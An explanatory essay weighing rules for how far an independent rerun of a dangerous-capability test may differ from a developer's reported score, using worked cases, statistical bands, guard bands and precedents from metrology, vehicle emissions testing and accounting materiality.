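# How far an independent rerun may differ from a developer's reported score near a dangerous-capability threshold

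## Reported scores, reruns and thresholds

Before releasing an advanced AI model, developers test it for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. A test is usually a set of tasks, and the score is usually the percentage the model completes. The developer publishes the score or files it with a regulator, and compares it with a threshold set in advance. If the score is below the threshold, the developer releases the model with ordinary precautions. Otherwise, it has to add stronger safeguards or halt.

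When an outside party reruns a developer's test, its score will almost certainly differ from the reported one, because a language model's answers vary from one run to the next. Near the threshold, a difference of a few percentage points can determine whether the company may release its model. Someone therefore has to decide how large a difference to accept before investigating, and whether that limit should be the same everywhere on the scale and whether the rerun scores higher or lower.

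The *reported score* (R) is the result the developer publishes or files. The *rerun score* (X) is what an independent party gets from the same test on the same model. The *capability threshold* (T) is the score or capability level that triggers the stronger safeguards or the halt. The *discrepancy tolerance* is the largest gap between R and X accepted without further inquiry.

### From a test to a decision

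The percentage of tasks an AI system completes means little for safety until somebody connects it to a way of doing harm. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make that connection, starting from the decision that the test will inform. In its running example, a decision maker must allow or refuse the deployment of an AI system and worries about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The example then narrows to attacks by insiders, specifically software developers who work at such a site and know it well but have no training in cybersecurity. They can already program and have little need to scout the network from outside, so tests of those skills would not help much. They lack a way to move from one machine to others inside the network while keeping the ability to run malicious code, so that is the capability to test. One possible threshold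 is producing code that makes such moves and that standard security products would probably miss.

Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be reasonably convenient to measure and to have a real link to the feared attack. They also want experts who see the results to be able to agree on whether the model has crossed it. They want arguments over definitions to happen during test design, because a dispute at the final assessment is far more of a problem. A rerun can still cause a late dispute, since everyone may accept that the threshold is 50% and that a score of 42% is below it, yet have no agreed way to interpret a second team's score of 49%.

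*False clearance* means treating a model as below the threshold when it is above, which may lead to the release of a model with serious risks. A *false alarm* is the reverse, and leads to needless restrictions on a useful model. Gekker and colleagues add that if tests are too strict, people may gradually stop trusting them before a real risk appears.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026) describes a common response when a model crosses a threshold. If the model appears very capable at hacking or biology, its developer may make it decline certain tasks for the general public. The decision need not depend on one percentage. In the infrastructure example, experts weigh the results before anyone allows deployment. The cases below simplify this to a single numerical threshold so that the effect of a tolerance is easy to see.

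### What a rerun needs

The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists confirming a developer's own evaluations as one use of outside assessment. This takes more access than many outside assessors get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance, and auditors begin reproducing the company's tests only at the second. At the lowest level, an outside team typically spends a few weeks sending the model inputs and reading its outputs. It runs its own tests and takes the company's statements largely at face value. At the second level, auditors spend months, read internal documents and samples of the testing logs, and rerun some of the company's evaluations to check that the company conducted them as it described. The paper's rough cost estimates are $300,000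 to $600,000 for the lowest level and $1 million or more for the second.

A rerun must use the same model as the original test, which is hard to establish because developers keep many versions of a model at once, including training checkpoints, previews for partners and variants for particular customers. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors build statistical signatures of a model's behaviour to confirm that the version under audit is the one in use. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), a replay study of AI models that write code, the researchers could not verify that both runs had used identical model files, so they do not treat the second run's scores as evidence of what the original models could do.

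Even with identical model files, a rerun can differ from the reported score, because a model's behaviour also depends on its standing instructions, the filters around it, the tools it can call and its memory. A company can change any of these without changing the model itself, and audit results then go out of date, which Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift". Guardrails matter most here, because testers trying to find the upper limit of what a model can do want a version that does not refuse harmful requests. If the developer tested that version and the outside party has only the public product, the rerun will produce a lower score even if the underlying model is equally capable.

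A rerun can also differ from the original in its tasks and scoring. Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology*, a guide from a public collection of AI tests on a UK government site, lists what someone rebuilding a test has to specify, including which part of the dataset to use, how to word and format the prompts, how to score partial or invalid answers, which software versions to install and how many runs to make with different random seeds. The collection's separate *Technical Contribution Guide* tells contributors to give a test a new version number whenever a change could affect its results, so that readers can see when two scores come from different versions. Tests of dangerous capabilities are harder to rerun because the tasks themselves may be hazardous. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, summarises a post by its Canadian counterpart that argues for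 openness about methods while withholding sensitive details such as weapons-related and cyber datasets. Rerunning a test with withheld tasks requires private access to them.

All of this depends on the developer's cooperation, which no law currently requires, according to NPR. The reports that accompany new models can give little detail about how the developer reached its results. Evaluators also have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its public release, but got four and cut the scope of its work. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

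### Three sources of a gap

If an outside team overcomes these difficulties and its score still differs from the developer's, the difference can come from chance, the set-up, or misreporting.

Scores can differ by chance, even when nobody has done anything wrong, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and because a test uses a limited number of tasks. A new batch of tasks from the same pool will be a little easier or harder for that particular model. Statisticians can calculate the likely size of this variation, which shrinks as the number of tasks and runs grows. The formulas are part of the case for a statistical tolerance.

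Repeating a test does not shrink differences caused by set-up. If one team gives the model a better prompt, a longer time limit or a tool that the other left out, the gap will remain after a thousand repetitions. Much of this comes under *elicitation*, which means the prompting, tools, computing effort and fine-tuning (a further round of training) that testers use to bring out what a model can do. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of reasoning benchmarks called ARC-AGI, may test a model on the latest of them under two conditions. One uses a minimal interface that is the same for every company's model, and the other uses features that the model's developer designed for managing long tasks. ARC Prize reports the two results separately because it considers them answers to different questions. If a developer had used one condition and an outside team the other, the gap between their scores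 would not be evidence about anyone's honesty.

With enough runs, evaluators can measure the effects of chance and set-up separately. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) does this for an AI judge, a language model that grades the answers of other models. The study measures the disagreement between repeated runs under the same instructions, then subtracts this baseline from the disagreement found when the instructions change. The remainder, which it attributes to the instructions, was between 7.6 and 23.4 percentage points, depending on the margin of the verdict. One run by the developer and one by an outsider are not enough to establish such a baseline.

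Misreporting means publishing a number that the developer's own testing does not support. This can happen through a clerical error, by running the test five times and publishing the least worrying result, or by leaving out the tasks on which the model did alarmingly well. Brundage and colleagues think that audits at their second level can catch sloppiness and cherry-picking, but they do not expect them to catch sophisticated fraud, because auditors at that level still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

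The cause of a gap between a reported score and a rerun score can't be determined from the two numbers alone. If a developer reports 42% and an outside team's rerun gives 49%, the rerun's tasks may have suited the model slightly better, the outside team may have let the model retry after a failed command, or the developer may have obtained 48% and published 42%. The line between a set-up difference and misreporting is also blurred, because a weak prompt gives the same score whether someone picked it in a hurry or on purpose. To identify the cause, an investigator needs repeated runs, a trial of each team's set-up by the other, and the developer's logs. Gathering this evidence takes money and can strain goodwill, so a discrepancy tolerance is in effect a rule for when a gap justifies doing it.

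In 2024, ARC Prize found a large gap between one program's scores on two sets of puzzles that it had meant to be equally hard, and no one was suspected of bad faith. *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that the program, which had won a 2020 competition on ARC-AGI puzzles, scored 39% on the public set and 17% on a new, semi-private set. ARC Prize said the cause might be the small size of the sets, leakage of public puzzles into the models' training data, solutions fitted too closely to the public examples, or a difference in difficulty, but that it did not know which. Difficulty alone does not easily explain the gap, since another entry, by the engineer Ryan Greenblatt, scored 42% and 43% on the same two sets.

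Agreement between two scores is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If both teams elicit the model's abilities poorly, both scores will be low and the gap between them small. The rerun can then fall within the tolerance even though both scores are far below the model's real ability, because a tolerance only limits the difference between the scores.

### Three cases

The rest of the discussion uses an invented test with 200 tasks and a capability threshold of 50%, so a model reaches the threshold when it completes 100 tasks. Each run, whether by the developer or the outside party, uses a fresh set of 200 comparable tasks, so chance in the selection of tasks affects both scores. The example assumes that the sets are comparable, an assumption that can fail, as the ARC-AGI puzzles show.

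| Case | Reported score (R) | Rerun score (X) | Gap (X − R) | Rerun's distance below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42% (84 tasks) | 49% (98 tasks) | +7 points | 1 point |
| B | 15% (30 tasks) | 25% (50 tasks) | +10 points | 25 points |
| C | 49% (98 tasks) | 38% (76 tasks) | −11 points | 12 points |

The rules in the following sections differ on which of these cases an auditor should flag for further inquiry. All six scores are below the 50% threshold, so no rerun by itself overturns the developer's conclusion that the model is under it. Case A has the smallest gap, but its rerun came within two tasks of the threshold. In Case B, the outside party's score was two-thirds higher than the developer's, but both are far below the threshold. Case C has the widest gap, but its rerun score was lower than the developer's, and so less worrying.

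### Which error is the unsafe one

A higher score on a dangerous-capability test indicates greater danger, so the unsafe error is to report a score that is too low. *Under-reporting* means that the reported score is lower than the rerun score, as in Cases A and B, whether the cause is error, weak testing or intent. *Over-reporting* means that the reported score is higher than the rerun score, as in Case C.

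The Frontier Model Forum describes risk assessment as having two stages, one for a model's capabilities and one for the mitigations around it, so developers also test their safeguards. If a developer reports that its filter blocks 98% of harmful requests and an outside team finds that it blocks 90%, the danger is that the developer's score is too high. If the same results were given as the share of harmful requests that get through, 2% against 10%, the danger would be that the developer's score is too low, as it is for capability scores. All scores below are capability scores unless the text says otherwise, and the directions are reversed for safeguard scores where higher means safer.

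### Published tolerances

No AI law, code of practice or company framework appears to set a numerical tolerance for reruns of dangerous-capability tests, though this is based on a few searches in late 2026, not a reading of every such document. Inspect Evals tells contributors to document "acceptable discrepancies" from published results, such as small differences due to prompt formatting or randomness, but lets them decide how large a discrepancy is acceptable.

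At least one rule outside dangerous capabilities sets numerical limits. ARC Prize verifies selected entries from the public by running them on its semi-private puzzles, and it accepts a new score if the public and semi-private results are in "good agreement". That means within 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3, in either direction. The limits differ because the two sets of puzzles are closer in difficulty on some versions than on others, so each limit has to allow for a known difference between the tasks as well as chance. People who enter a reasoning benchmark also want a high score, whereas a developer near a danger threshold has reason to prefer a low one. Even so, the limits can be applied to the three cases as plain numbers. A limit of 3 points would flag all of them, a limit of 10 would flag only C, where the developer had reported the higher score,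 and a limit of 15 would flag none.

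## The case for one statistical tolerance at every score

ARC Prize's limits are fixed numbers of points. A statistical tolerance is instead based on how much two honest runs of a test usually differ, and an auditor investigates only gaps too large to be explained by chance. The tolerance doesn't depend on the capability threshold or on whether the rerun scored higher or lower.

Nobody seems to have proposed exactly this rule for dangerous-capability tests. It is a reconstruction from the advice of statisticians who work on AI evaluation, mostly on whether one model is better than another. Much of the later work builds on Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller recommends treating a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool, so that a score estimates what the model would get on the whole pool, and publishing a standard error with it. Reporting this uncertainty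 is now close to official advice in the United States. In 2026 NIST, the government's standards institute, asked for comments on draft guidance for automated benchmarks, which according to Executive Gov recommends confidence intervals or standard errors.

### How wide the band is

A standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score over the whole pool. For a test with pass-or-fail tasks it depends only on the score and the number of tasks. To get the standard error of the gap between two separate runs, Miller squares the two standard errors, adds them and takes the square root. With R and X written as proportions and n tasks in each run:

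$$SE(X-R)=\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}+\frac{X(1-X)}{n}}$$

Multiplying the standard error of the gap by 1.96 gives the 95% band. If two runs differ only by chance, about 95 gaps in 100 will fall inside it. In Case A, 0.42 × 0.58 is 0.2436 and 0.49 × 0.51 is 0.2499. Their sum divided by 200 is about 0.00247, and the square root of that is 0.0497. Multiplying the root by 1.96 gives 9.7 percentage points.

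| Case | Reported score | Rerun score | Gap | 95% band | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42% | 49% | +7 points | ±9.7 points | Accept |
| B | 15% | 25% | +10 points | ±7.8 points | Flag |
| C | 49% | 38% | −11 points | ±9.7 points | Flag |

The same rule gives a narrower band in Case B because pass-or-fail scores vary most around 50% and less towards either end of the scale. The rate of needless inquiries stays constant, at about 5% of honest reruns. The invented test has its threshold at 50%, so the rule is most lenient at the score that decides release. With a threshold at 10%, the band near the threshold would be only about 6 points.

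A fixed margin can't hold that rate constant. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, compare published scores for the same model from different organisations and flag any that diverge by more than 5%, wherever they lie on the scale. Of 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, 94 exceeded the limit. They acknowledge that the threshold is uniform and ignores sampling variance. Inspect Evals has used a similar margin. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe checking that new versions of a test match reference results to within 5% either way, and investigating when they don't. If 5% means percentage points, the limit would flag roughly three in ten honest reruns when both scores are near 50% and each comes from a single run of 200 fresh tasks. On a test with 10,000 tasks, chance rarely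 produces a gap above 1.4 points, so the same limit would be far too loose.

### Reused tasks, repeated attempts and related tasks

The table assumes that each run uses fresh tasks and gives the model one attempt at each. If the outside party reuses the developer's tasks, neither run can get an easier set, so the scores differ only because the model performs inconsistently on the same task. Statisticians call this a paired comparison because it uses the difference between the two scores on each task. Giving the model several attempts at each task reduces the effect of its inconsistency on the scores.

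Miller works through a test whose tasks are spread evenly from impossible to certain. A third of the variance then comes from which tasks the tester happened to draw, and two-thirds from the model's answering differently each time. Applied to two runs of one model on 200 tasks, in the same set-up, his figures give these bands for scores near 50%:

| Design of the rerun | 95% band |
|---|---|
| Fresh tasks, one attempt each | ±9.8 points |
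| Fresh tasks, ten attempts each | ±6.2 points |
| Same tasks, one attempt each | ±8.0 points |
| Same tasks, ten attempts each | ±2.5 points |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports a similar pattern for typical pairs of different models on a 164-question programming test. The smallest significant difference falls from 11 points to 8 with either pairing or averaging, and to between 2 and 4 with both. So Case A's verdict depends on the evaluation's design. An auditor would accept a 7-point gap after one attempt per task but flag it after ten, even on fresh tasks.

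Pairing answers a narrower question. Wang points out that allowing for run-to-run noise alone is enough only for someone who cares about one specific set of questions. That is true of an auditor checking whether the developer ran the test as described, but anyone asking how capable the model is also has to allow for the choice of tasks. Pairing also needs results for each task, from the same tasks on both sides. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes rerunning three models on fourteen public benchmarks and matching the results to the official records item by item. On one benchmark no items matched, because a change in row order inside the data-processing software had led the two sides to select different examples using the same recipe.

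The band should be wider when tasks are related. If ten hacking tasks all take place in one simulated network, a model that fails to get into the network may fail all ten, and the ten results then provide little more information than one result would. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which adds the correlation within each group of related tasks to the ordinary formula. The clustered error was about three times the ordinary one on a reading test where many questions share a passage, and 1.88 times on a mathematics test that repeats each question in many languages. Multiplying by 1.88 would widen the bands in the three cases to about 18, 15 and 18 points, and all three gaps would fall within them.

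Even a clustered band can be too narrow when a language model grades the answers. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, finds that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications, one of them a safety test, because they leave out the choice of grader and the wording of prompts. Adding more tasks doesn't fix this. But on a multiple-choice test with an answer key, prompt wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score, so the correction matters much less for tests that a program can mark. One reason to leave the correction out of the tolerance is that, if the outside party is supposed to use the developer's prompts and grader, the auditor wants to find any gap caused by a different grader.

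### Why use the same rule everywhere

An auditor applying the rule needs the two sets of results, the design of the test and an agreed error rate. The auditor and the developer don't have to settle how dangerous the model is, which is useful because many thresholds are disputed and some, like the one in the infrastructure example, are stated in words rather than numbers. The verdict on a rerun also remains valid if the developer later moves the threshold.

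The parties can fix everything before anyone runs the model, so neither can choose the formula that suits the result. In wastewater regulation, EPA's *Module 6* (2024), a training text from the US Environmental Protection Agency, likewise tells permit writers and permit holders not to choose a statistical method after toxicity testing has begun. In AI research, the method in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also fixes limits in advance for what counts as equivalent, and it includes a trial comparison of two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. An auditor could borrow the trial comparison to check that the band is about right for a particular test. The calculations need no new mathematics. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library for paired and clustered comparisons and says that every routine in the library is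 decades old.

The best argument for the rule, I would say on its defenders' behalf, is Case B.

Suppose a developer reports a score of 15% and an outsider's rerun gets 25%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one honest rerun in a hundred, so something probably differed between the two tests. If the developer used a weak set-up, it may use the same one on its next model, which could be much closer to the threshold. A rule that ignored gaps at low scores would not catch the weak set-up until then.

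### What the rule lets through and what it catches

Critics can point to the same two cases. In Case A the rerun comes within two tasks of the threshold, yet the auditor accepts the report without further inquiry. Acceptance is also weak evidence that the report was right. If the developer's testing understated the model's score by 7 points, a rerun of this size would reveal it only about three times in ten. Miller gives a comparable figure for two models answering the same 198 questions. The smallest difference the comparison will detect 80% of the time is 13.2 points with one attempt per question and 7.5 points with ten.

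In Case B both scores are at least 25 points below the threshold, so the auditor's inquiry can't change the release decision unless it uncovers something much larger than the gap between them. A developer that honestly reports 20 independent tests also has a 64% chance of at least one false flag. The standard correction is to require stronger evidence on each test, but with 20 tests it would widen the bands in the three cases to about 15, 12 and 15 points, and the auditor would flag none of them.

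### Noisy tests get more room

The band depends on how noisy the test is, which the developer often decides. If the invented test had 50 tasks instead of 200, the band in Case A would double to 19.5 points. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one 95-task test of tool use, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Two single runs could differ by about 15 points before anyone had statistical grounds for suspicion. A careful developer with a large, stable test, however, would face questions over a gap of 3 points.

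*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) proposes an even more generous rule, which counts a difference only if it exceeds the sum of the two teams' ranges, meaning the gap between each team's best and worst runs. If both teams had the 18.9-point range seen on the tool-use test, their scores would have to differ by nearly 38 points. A range can only grow as a team adds runs, so more testing makes this rule laxer. The paper does call the rule deliberately conservative and says it does not replace a calibrated test when there are enough runs.

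Regulators have faced this problem in wastewater testing. Laboratories expose small animals such as water fleas to a factory's effluent and compare them with a control group in clean water. Under the traditional method, the effluent passes unless the difference is statistically significant. EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Test of Significant Toxicity Technical Document* (2010) explains that an imprecise test could pass toxic effluent, while a very precise one could fail effluent over a negligible difference. The permit holder had no incentive to produce precise data and was at a disadvantage if it did. EPA's alternative presumes that the effluent is toxic until the data show that the exposed animals' results exceed a set fraction of the control group's, 75% in tests of long-term effects. More replicates then help a permit holder whose effluent is clean.

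Under a reversed rule for reruns, reviewers might presume that the true gap exceeds 10 points, and accept the report only if the whole 95% interval around the observed gap lies within 10 points of zero. Case A would fail, because its interval runs from −2.7 to 16.7. If both sides made ten attempts at the same 200 tasks and still found a gap of 7 points, the interval would run from about 4.5 to 9.5 and the report would pass. Greater precision would therefore help the developer, but somebody would have to choose the 10 points, which no formula supplies. The rule would also penalise honest developers with noisy tests. *EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity (TST)*, a conference paper on the wastewater method, raises the same objection for permit holders whose test animals vary a lot. A milder change would keep the original rule but require a minimum precision, such as a band no wider than 5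 points. For scores near 50%, that would take about 770 fresh tasks per run, or far fewer with reused tasks and repeated attempts.

### Separate rules for consistency and safety

Defenders of the statistical tolerance can reply to the complaint about Case A that the tolerance should test only whether two scores are consistent, and that a separate rule should decide whether the model is safely below the threshold. In Case A the scores are consistent, which gives the auditor grounds to combine them. The combined result is 182 successes in 400 tasks, or 45.5%, with a 95% interval from 40.6% to 50.4%. Because the interval includes the threshold, a safety rule such as a guard band below the threshold could still hold up the release without anyone accusing the developer of misreporting. In Case B the model is well below the threshold on either score, but the developer still has a discrepancy to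 explain.

The reply holds only if the second rule exists. A regulator that adopts only the consistency rule will accept Case A, and readers may take "consistent with the developer's report" to mean "safe". Both rules also draw on the same budget, so an auditor who can fund only one inquiry would have to choose between Case B, where the discrepancy is hard to attribute to chance, and Case A, where a few more successful tasks would change what the company may release.

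## The case for a tolerance that depends on distance from the threshold

A gap between two scores matters to the extent that it could change the decision about the model. On this view, the acceptable gap should be small near the threshold and can be larger far from it. This is one reason for an auditor who can pay for only one inquiry to choose Case A over Case B.

Like the statistical tolerance, this position is a reconstruction. It draws on metrology (the science of measurement), car regulation and accounting, where inspectors and auditors regularly have to judge figures close to a limit.

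### Guard bands

The standard metrology guide on the subject is JCGM 106, written by a joint committee of international measurement bodies and republished by one of them, the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). The guide distinguishes a limit on the true value from a limit on the measured value. For example, a rule might limit mercury in industrial waste water to 10 nanograms per litre. This is the tolerance limit, and it applies to the true concentration. An inspector has only a measurement, and compares it with an acceptance limit, which can be lower. The interval between the two limits is called the *guard band*.

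Without a guard band, an inspector accepts any measured value up to the tolerance limit. The guide calls this simple acceptance and puts the chance of a wrong decision at up to 50%. The chance is that high when the measurement falls almost exactly on the limit, because the true value is then about equally likely to be on either side. Adding a guard band lowers the acceptance limit, which makes a bad item less likely to pass and a good one more likely to fail.

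For a capability test, the tolerance limit is the threshold T, and the acceptance limit is

$$A = T - z\,u$$

where u is the standard uncertainty of the score and z depends on how sure the inspector wants to be. If chance is the only source of error, u is the standard error. For 95% confidence that a passing model is really below the threshold, z is 1.645. On the invented test, u is about 3.5 points for scores near 50%, so the guard band is 5.8 points wide and the acceptance limit is about 44.2%. A model passes if it solves at most 88 of the 200 tasks.

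The rerun score of 49% in Case A does not pass. Given only that score, an auditor would put the probability that the model's true score is above the threshold at about 39%. Case B's rerun score of 25% passes easily. In Case C, the rerun score of 38% passes, although the developer's 49% would not have.

Guard bands cause some acceptable items to be rejected. In one of the OIML guide's worked examples, a factory makes resistors, of which 10 in every 100 are out of specification. With a narrow guard band, the factory's inspectors catch nine of those ten but also reject seven of the 90 good ones. On the invented test, a model with a true score of 44% would fail about half the time, although that score is below the threshold. Asking for 99% confidence would lower the acceptance limit to 41.8%, and even the developer's 42% in Case A would then fail. The guide treats the choice of limits as a business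 or policy decision. *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis* (Phillips and Krystek, 2014) also separates working out the uncertainty, a technical job, from choosing the decision rule, which depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

A guard band rewards precision. Using 800 tasks instead of 200 raises the acceptance limit to 47.1%, so a developer whose model scores 45% has a reason to pay for the larger test. Under the statistical tolerance, a noisier test allowed a larger difference between the developer's reported score and the rerun.

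The auditor also has to decide which score to compare with the limit. Combining the two runs in Case A gave 45.5% on 400 tasks, which passes because it is just below the acceptance limit of 45.9%. But the guide describes a guard band of twice the standard uncertainty as a common choice, which keeps the chance of a false acceptance to at most 2.3%. That guard band lowers the limit to 45.0%, and the combined score fails. Since either guard band is defensible, the auditor should choose one before seeing the results. Combining the runs makes sense only if both teams used the same set-up, because otherwise it averages a better measurement with a worse one.

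### Errors that all go one way

The guide assumes that the laboratory has corrected for every significant systematic effect it knows about. This assumption is hard to meet in AI evaluations, because weak elicitation lowers scores and evaluators seldom know by how much.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a simple model of the problem. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and take the result of testing to be the highest level that any test detects. That result is a lower bound, since a system may be more dangerous than the tests reveal but, in their model, can't be less. If the system's true level is $y_t$ and the threshold is $y^*$, the chance that the tests detect the crossing is

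$$1-\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

where r is the sensitivity of the tests at each level (and u here is just a position on the scale). Suppose the sensitivity is the same everywhere. The formula then implies that a system must exceed the threshold by three times the tests' average shortfall before evaluators have a 95% chance of noticing.

A guard band that covers only chance does not account for weak elicitation. An auditor who believed that weak elicitation had lowered the score by 3 points could subtract those points too, which would lower the acceptance limit from 44.2% to 41.2%. But the auditor would have to rely on judgement for the 3-point figure and could not get it by comparing the two teams' scores.

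### A tolerance that slides with the reported score

A guard band applies to one score at a time and sets no limit on the gap between two. One way to get a discrepancy tolerance out of the same idea is to make it a fixed share of the distance between the reported score and the threshold:

$$\text{tolerance} = k\,(T-R), \qquad 0 \le k \le 1$$

This formula is an illustration, not a rule in use. With k = 0.5, Case A gets a tolerance of 4 points, half the distance from 42% to 50%. Its rerun differed from the reported score by 7 points, so the auditor investigates. Case B gets a tolerance of 17.5 points, so the auditor accepts its difference of 10. The statistical tolerance gave the opposite verdict in both cases.

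When k = 0.5, the rule accepts a gap only if it is no larger than the distance between the rerun score and the threshold. In Case A, the outside team found 7 points that the developer had missed, and 1 point remains. If a third team found just 1 more point, the model would reach the threshold. In Case B, the outside team found 10 points and 25 remain, so a third team could repeat that improvement twice without reaching the threshold.

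At k = 0 the tolerance is zero. Nearly half of honest reruns would then lead to an inquiry, because an honest rerun is about as likely to come out above the reported score as below it. At k = 1 the tolerance is the whole distance to the threshold, so the auditor checks only which side of the threshold the rerun falls on.

| k | Tolerance in Case A (gap 7) | Tolerance in Case B (gap 10) | Auditor investigates |
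|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 0 points | Both |
| 0.25 | 2 points | 8.75 points | Both |
| 0.5 | 4 points | 17.5 points | A |
| 0.75 | 6 points | 26.25 points | A |
| 1 | 8 points | 35 points | Neither |

Any k between about 0.29 and 0.87 gives the same two verdicts as 0.5, so the parties wouldn't need to agree on an exact value to reach them. In Case C, the reported score was 1 point below the threshold, which gives a tolerance of half a point, and the rerun scored 11 points lower. The auditor would investigate only if the tolerance applied in both directions. The formula also gives a developer a wider tolerance for reporting a lower score, which creates an obvious incentive to game the reported score.

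### When chance exceeds the tolerance

Nothing in the sliding formula depends on the number of tasks, so close to the threshold it demands more agreement than two honest runs can deliver. Take a model whose true score is 42%, tested twice on 200 fresh tasks. The second score will exceed the first by more than 4 points about one time in five, purely by chance. The problem gets worse as the model approaches the threshold:

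| True score | Tolerance at k = 0.5 | Honest reruns above the tolerance | Tasks per run to reduce that to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 points | about 1% | about 110 |
| 42% | 4 points | about 20% | about 820 |
| 44% | 3 points | about 26% | about 1,500 |
| 48% | 1 point | about 40% | about 13,500 |

The third column assumes 200 tasks per run and a tolerance worked out from the true score. In practice the auditor would work it out from the developer's own noisy score, and the 20% would fall to about 15%, because a developer's run that comes out low by luck also gets a wider tolerance. The last column comes from the one-sided version of the band in the previous section. For a tolerance d and a true score p, both as proportions, the number of tasks in each run is

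$$n = 2\,p\,(1-p)\left(\frac{1.645}{d}\right)^2$$

Halving the tolerance takes about four times as many tasks. With 200 tasks per run, the sliding tolerance is narrower than the 95% band for chance variation when the reported score is above about 34%, so the rule needs a larger test to work as intended at those scores. Even with 820 tasks, a developer whose testing understated the score by exactly 4 points would avoid an inquiry about half the time.

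Rerunning the developer's own tasks, with ten attempts at each, is cheaper. Based on the earlier figures, it would shrink the one-sided band to about 2 points with only 200 tasks. That is narrow enough for Case A but not for a model at 48%. Like any paired comparison, it also wouldn't show how the model would do on other tasks.

If more tasks are not available, the auditor can stop trying to explain the gap and treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Guarded acceptance already works this way, since a score inside the guard band doesn't count as safely below the threshold. The developer adds the stronger safeguards, and nobody has to establish whether it misreported anything. Some honest developers whose models are a few points below the threshold will have to add them too, though this may still cost less than writing thousands of new hacking or biology tasks.

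Treating a model as having crossed the threshold is different from showing that it has. The OIML guide has a separate procedure, guarded rejection, for authorities who want clear evidence before acting against someone. If the speed limit is 100 km/h and a radar gun's standard uncertainty is 2%, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets from about 107 km/h. On the invented test, showing with 95% confidence that a model is above the threshold would require a score of about 55.8%. If a single run scores between 44.2% and 55.8%, the auditor can't establish that the model is above the threshold or that it is below it.

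UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), a guide from the body that accredits British laboratories, describes decision rules with a third outcome for results like these. In one of its examples, a product's pressure may not exceed 120 kilopascals. The laboratory passes the product at or below 120, fails it above 130, and reports "Retest" in between. An auditor could do the same and order a larger test for scores in the middle range. The auditor should combine the new results with the old ones instead of keeping only the latest, because each separate run gives a model exactly at the threshold another 5% chance of passing.

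### Car tests near a limit

US car regulation already uses closeness to a limit to decide which results need a second test. A manufacturer tests a vehicle and submits the results to EPA, which may then test the vehicle itself. If EPA decides not to, the current Code of Federal Regulations requires the manufacturer to run a confirmatory test when the same vehicle configuration has failed an emission standard before, or when the vehicle's emissions exceeded a threshold that EPA sets for that model year as a percentage of the standard.

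The rules used to cover a tax threshold as well. EPA's *Control of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (1999) listed five triggers for a confirmatory test, including a fuel-economy figure close to a threshold for the Gas Guzzler Tax, a federal tax on cars that use a lot of fuel, and a figure that might make the car the most economical in its class. The current rules include neither of these two triggers.

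This is a good precedent for concentrating reruns where they could change a decision. It doesn't support a sliding tolerance, because the Code of Federal Regulations sets a fixed margin for the gap between tests. If the fuel economy in the confirmatory test differs from the original by 3% or more, the manufacturer must test again or accept the lower figure, whether or not the car is near a tax threshold. An AI regulator that copied the arrangement would order reruns mainly for models near a threshold, then apply the same tolerance to all of them.

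Under the car rules, a valid confirmatory result replaces the manufacturer's original for judging compliance with emission standards, even if the two are close. If an AI regulator did the same in Case A, it would judge the model on the rerun's 49% and would not need to decide whether a 7-point gap was too large.

### Small errors in company accounts

Accounting has a precedent closer to the sliding rule. Auditors ask whether an error is "material" (roughly, large enough to matter to an investor), and some companies treated errors below a fixed percentage as immaterial. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), guidance from the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), discusses a company whose errors together overstate net income by 4%. In the staff's view, misstatements are not immaterial "simply because they fall beneath a numerical threshold". Arthur Levitt, then the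 SEC's chairman, had said that materiality was not a matter of a 3% or 5% cutoff, according to FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*.

Mondaq's *A Broader View of Materiality* lists circumstances in which the bulletin says a small error can matter. In several of them, the error helps the company appear to cross a threshold. It may turn a loss into a profit, hide a failure to meet analysts' expectations, or affect whether the company complies with a regulation or a loan covenant (a loan condition, such as a minimum level of earnings). Suppose a company with $5 billion in sales loses $1 million but overstates its result by $2 million. The error is tiny relative to sales, but it turns the loss into a reported profit of $1 million.

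The nearest equivalent in AI testing would be a developer that reports 49% when the rerun gives 51%, with the threshold between the two. The 2-point gap falls within any statistical tolerance for 200 tasks, but the two scores require different decisions.

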